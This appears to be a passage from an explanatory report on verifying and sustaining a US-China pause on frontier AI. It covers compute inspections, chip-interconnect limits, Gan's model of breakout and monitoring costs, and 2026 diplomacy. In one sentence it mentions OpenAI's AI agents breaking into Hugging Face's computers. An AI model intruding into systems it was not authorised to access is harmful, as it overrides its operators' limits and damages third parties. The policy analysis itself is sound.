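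Inspectors could partly verify a country's computing logs by repeating a random sample of the logged computations and comparing the results. If the country had hidden a training run behind 500 false entries, repeating 1% of all entries would give a 99% chance of catching at least one. But the inspectors would need to run the other country's secret code, so both governments would have to trust the computers used for the checks, and it is hard to build a data centre that two rivals both trust.

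Limiting the connections between chips would reveal fewer secrets. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128, but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still answer users' questions, because sending text uses little bandwidth. Training a large model across many groups would be much harder, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, one full update might be two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at one megabyte a second. Researchers are finding ways to train with smaller and less frequent exchanges, so inspectors could not rely on this limit indefinitely.

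| Task | What countries could use now or soon | What needs more development |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Inspections, cameras and factory records | Chips that securely report their location |
| Check how countries use them | Slow outside connections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secure processors that monitor each chip, and data centres that both sides trust |
| Test a rival's model | Basic versions of hardware that runs only code both sides have approved | Protection against attacks by states, and better safety tests |

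Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that most of these methods needed years of research. But they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* said chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

Human inspectors would be cheap by the AI industry's standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends less than $250 million a year, about the 2025 price of 8,000 H100 chips, on checking nuclear material in more than 180 countries. The bigger drawbacks are that governments would have to admit rivals to sensitive sites and companies would risk exposing their methods. If nobody trusted the monitoring, countries might have to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it, which would end the income from existing AI.

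Both researchers work at MIRI, which wants a halt, so they have some reason to be optimistic about verification. But they conclude that it is probably feasible only if governments are strongly committed to it, and they acknowledge that checking for hidden training runs looks difficult.

### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments that decided to restrain AI later would still be able to. He identifies 15 developments that could make this harder and judges whether governments could reverse them. These are some of the most important:

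| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty |
| Better methods let people train dangerous models on few chips | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| The public gets the files of such a model | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| Rival states refuse inspections | Yes |

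Better training methods are probably the hardest to plan for. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the fast end of that range, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 30 in two years, so inspectors would have to check small data centres too.

Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling its use afterward would be much harder. A model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a few. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

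Time may already be running out for an agreement that restricts only new training. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could automate enough AI research to produce a catastrophic successor. METR's assessors think AI probably explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If the companies' internal models are approaching Barnett's threshold, such an agreement would come too late.

To keep the option open, he recommends that governments track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and limit the spread of chipmaking equipment. He also wants companies to report their capabilities and incidents, and suggests permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. These measures would not stop AI development.

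He argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That argument would have applied equally well in any earlier year, so it supports only measures with small drawbacks. Most of his proposals meet that standard, but he plays down the drawback of having small buyers rent chips from large cloud companies instead of owning them. Although renting would make the chips easier to track, it would also give a few companies more control over who can use AI.

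### What one country gains by stopping alone

Scher and colleagues expect that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. Gan assumes twelve months, based on figures from the AI Futures Project. The two estimates differ mainly in how much the follower learns from the leader.

In Gan's model, the follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap when the leader stops, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a stays constant, the catch-up time is

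T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

If diffusion provides about 80% of the follower's progress at first, a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up. Without diffusion it needs only six, because its own research doesn't slow down as it gets closer. The United States could therefore pause for longer if the follower depends heavily on American methods. Gan inferred the 80% from the assumed catch-up time rather than measuring it, so his model explains the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

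A deal between the United States and China would last longer, but only until developers elsewhere caught up. Without wider enforcement, it might delay superintelligence by about two years. If the compute needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, which several other countries could obtain. A longer delay would require those countries to join, or the two governments to control the supply of chips.

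A leader that slows down alone can increase the danger. Gan considers a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk of causing a catastrophe. If the follower is ignored, the rule cuts the leader's risk over the whole period from 75% to 65%. But when the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader most when the leader's models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and two dangerous projects run at the same time. A steadier slowdown, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers the worldwide risk to 41%.

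These percentages are for a very high-risk scenario in which the first country to finish can also make the other's AI safe. If it can't, Gan's twelve-month American pause lowers the worldwide risk only from 99% to 94%. Even a two-year joint pause would leave it at 79%, because the second country would still finish its AI under weaker safety practices. A pause agreement may therefore achieve little if both countries resume racing when it ends.

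### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

A breakout happens when a country leaves an agreement, openly or secretly, to race ahead. Gan's main finding is that a breakout gets faster the longer a pause lasts, even if everyone has obeyed until then. During the pause, the leading country and its follower stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that starts cheating in the second year can therefore put more compute into closing the same gap than it could have in the first, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.

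Inspectors could deter cheating without catching every case. In the payoff table, a follower gets 2.5 if it obeys and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch it in time, the leader resumes development and the follower gets 1.0. With a 32% chance of getting caught, cheating is worth about 2.5 on average, the same as obeying. Any higher chance makes obeying the better choice.

The inspectors have to achieve that 32% before the follower catches up. Let w be the number of months they have, and let C, T and R be the payoffs from joint restraint, successful cheating and a joint race. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect continuing cheating. To deter a breakout, they need

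m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w

With w at twelve months, m is ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or 0.032. Halving the time available doubles the monitoring required. Each country will pay for monitoring only while cooperation still leaves it with more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m, which gives these results:

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Payoff after monitoring costs | Can the agreement hold? |
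|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
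| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | It cannot start |

Plan A would hold AI at human level for about five years, far beyond any of these dates. It also calls for an enormous expansion of data centres, which would make a breakout faster. In Gan's equations, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that froze the stock of chips could stop it from shrinking. Krueger's "hardwired" pause would freeze the stock of training chips. An agreement would also have to prevent secret improvements in methods, which have the same effect as more chips.

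Keeping China further behind can allow more time for a delay, but it can also make an agreement harder to sustain. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the time needed to catch up, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. Better security at American companies might therefore gain more time than tighter limits on China's chips. But a country that expects to lose a race has less to gain from an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. If the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50% to 55%, and nothing else changes, the agreement fails after 10.8 months.

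The threat to resume development also has to be believable, and the fear of catastrophe that makes countries want an agreement can weaken that threat. A government that thought a race would probably kill everyone might keep waiting even after it caught its rival cheating, and the rival would know this. When Gan uses the 80% risk from his main scenario, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating for the first six months. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

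Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. He also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a leader that has paused. Yet in his scenario, if the leader observes the full three-year pause while the follower cheats, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only reaching that point first matters, cheating would gain the follower little, and the agreement could last longer. The more reliable conclusion is that inspections that are adequate in the first year may be too slow by the third.

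The chance of detection needed for deterrence is also low for such a dangerous technology. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, a country that cheats anyway will succeed 68% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in Gan's example. Governments would pay for it only if they valued an agreement much more than he assumes or if monitoring became much cheaper.

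### Where diplomacy stands

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the agreement does not single out systems more capable than people.

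The governments planned to discuss AI's risks and benefits at their next exchange in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as producing few breakthroughs. It notes that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

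A hotline for AI incidents could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's, officials could explain what had happened before China retaliated. But a hotline cannot show whether either country is secretly training a model. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a nuclear arms treaty that let each inspect the other's sites until 1987. Agreeing on AI inspections may not take as long, because negotiators can copy much of what their predecessors worked out.

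Four days after the summit, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

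According to Amodei, the accord also calls for steps similar to embedding evaluators, who could later help verify a limit on the pace of development. But a moral obligation does little to solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a company still gains by breaking its promise and racing.

The United States and China could start preparing for verification by exchanging the locations of their largest AI data centres through their new dialogue, as *The Closing Window* recommends. Satellites can already see many of these sites, so the exchange would reveal little, but it would give future inspectors a list to check against factory records.
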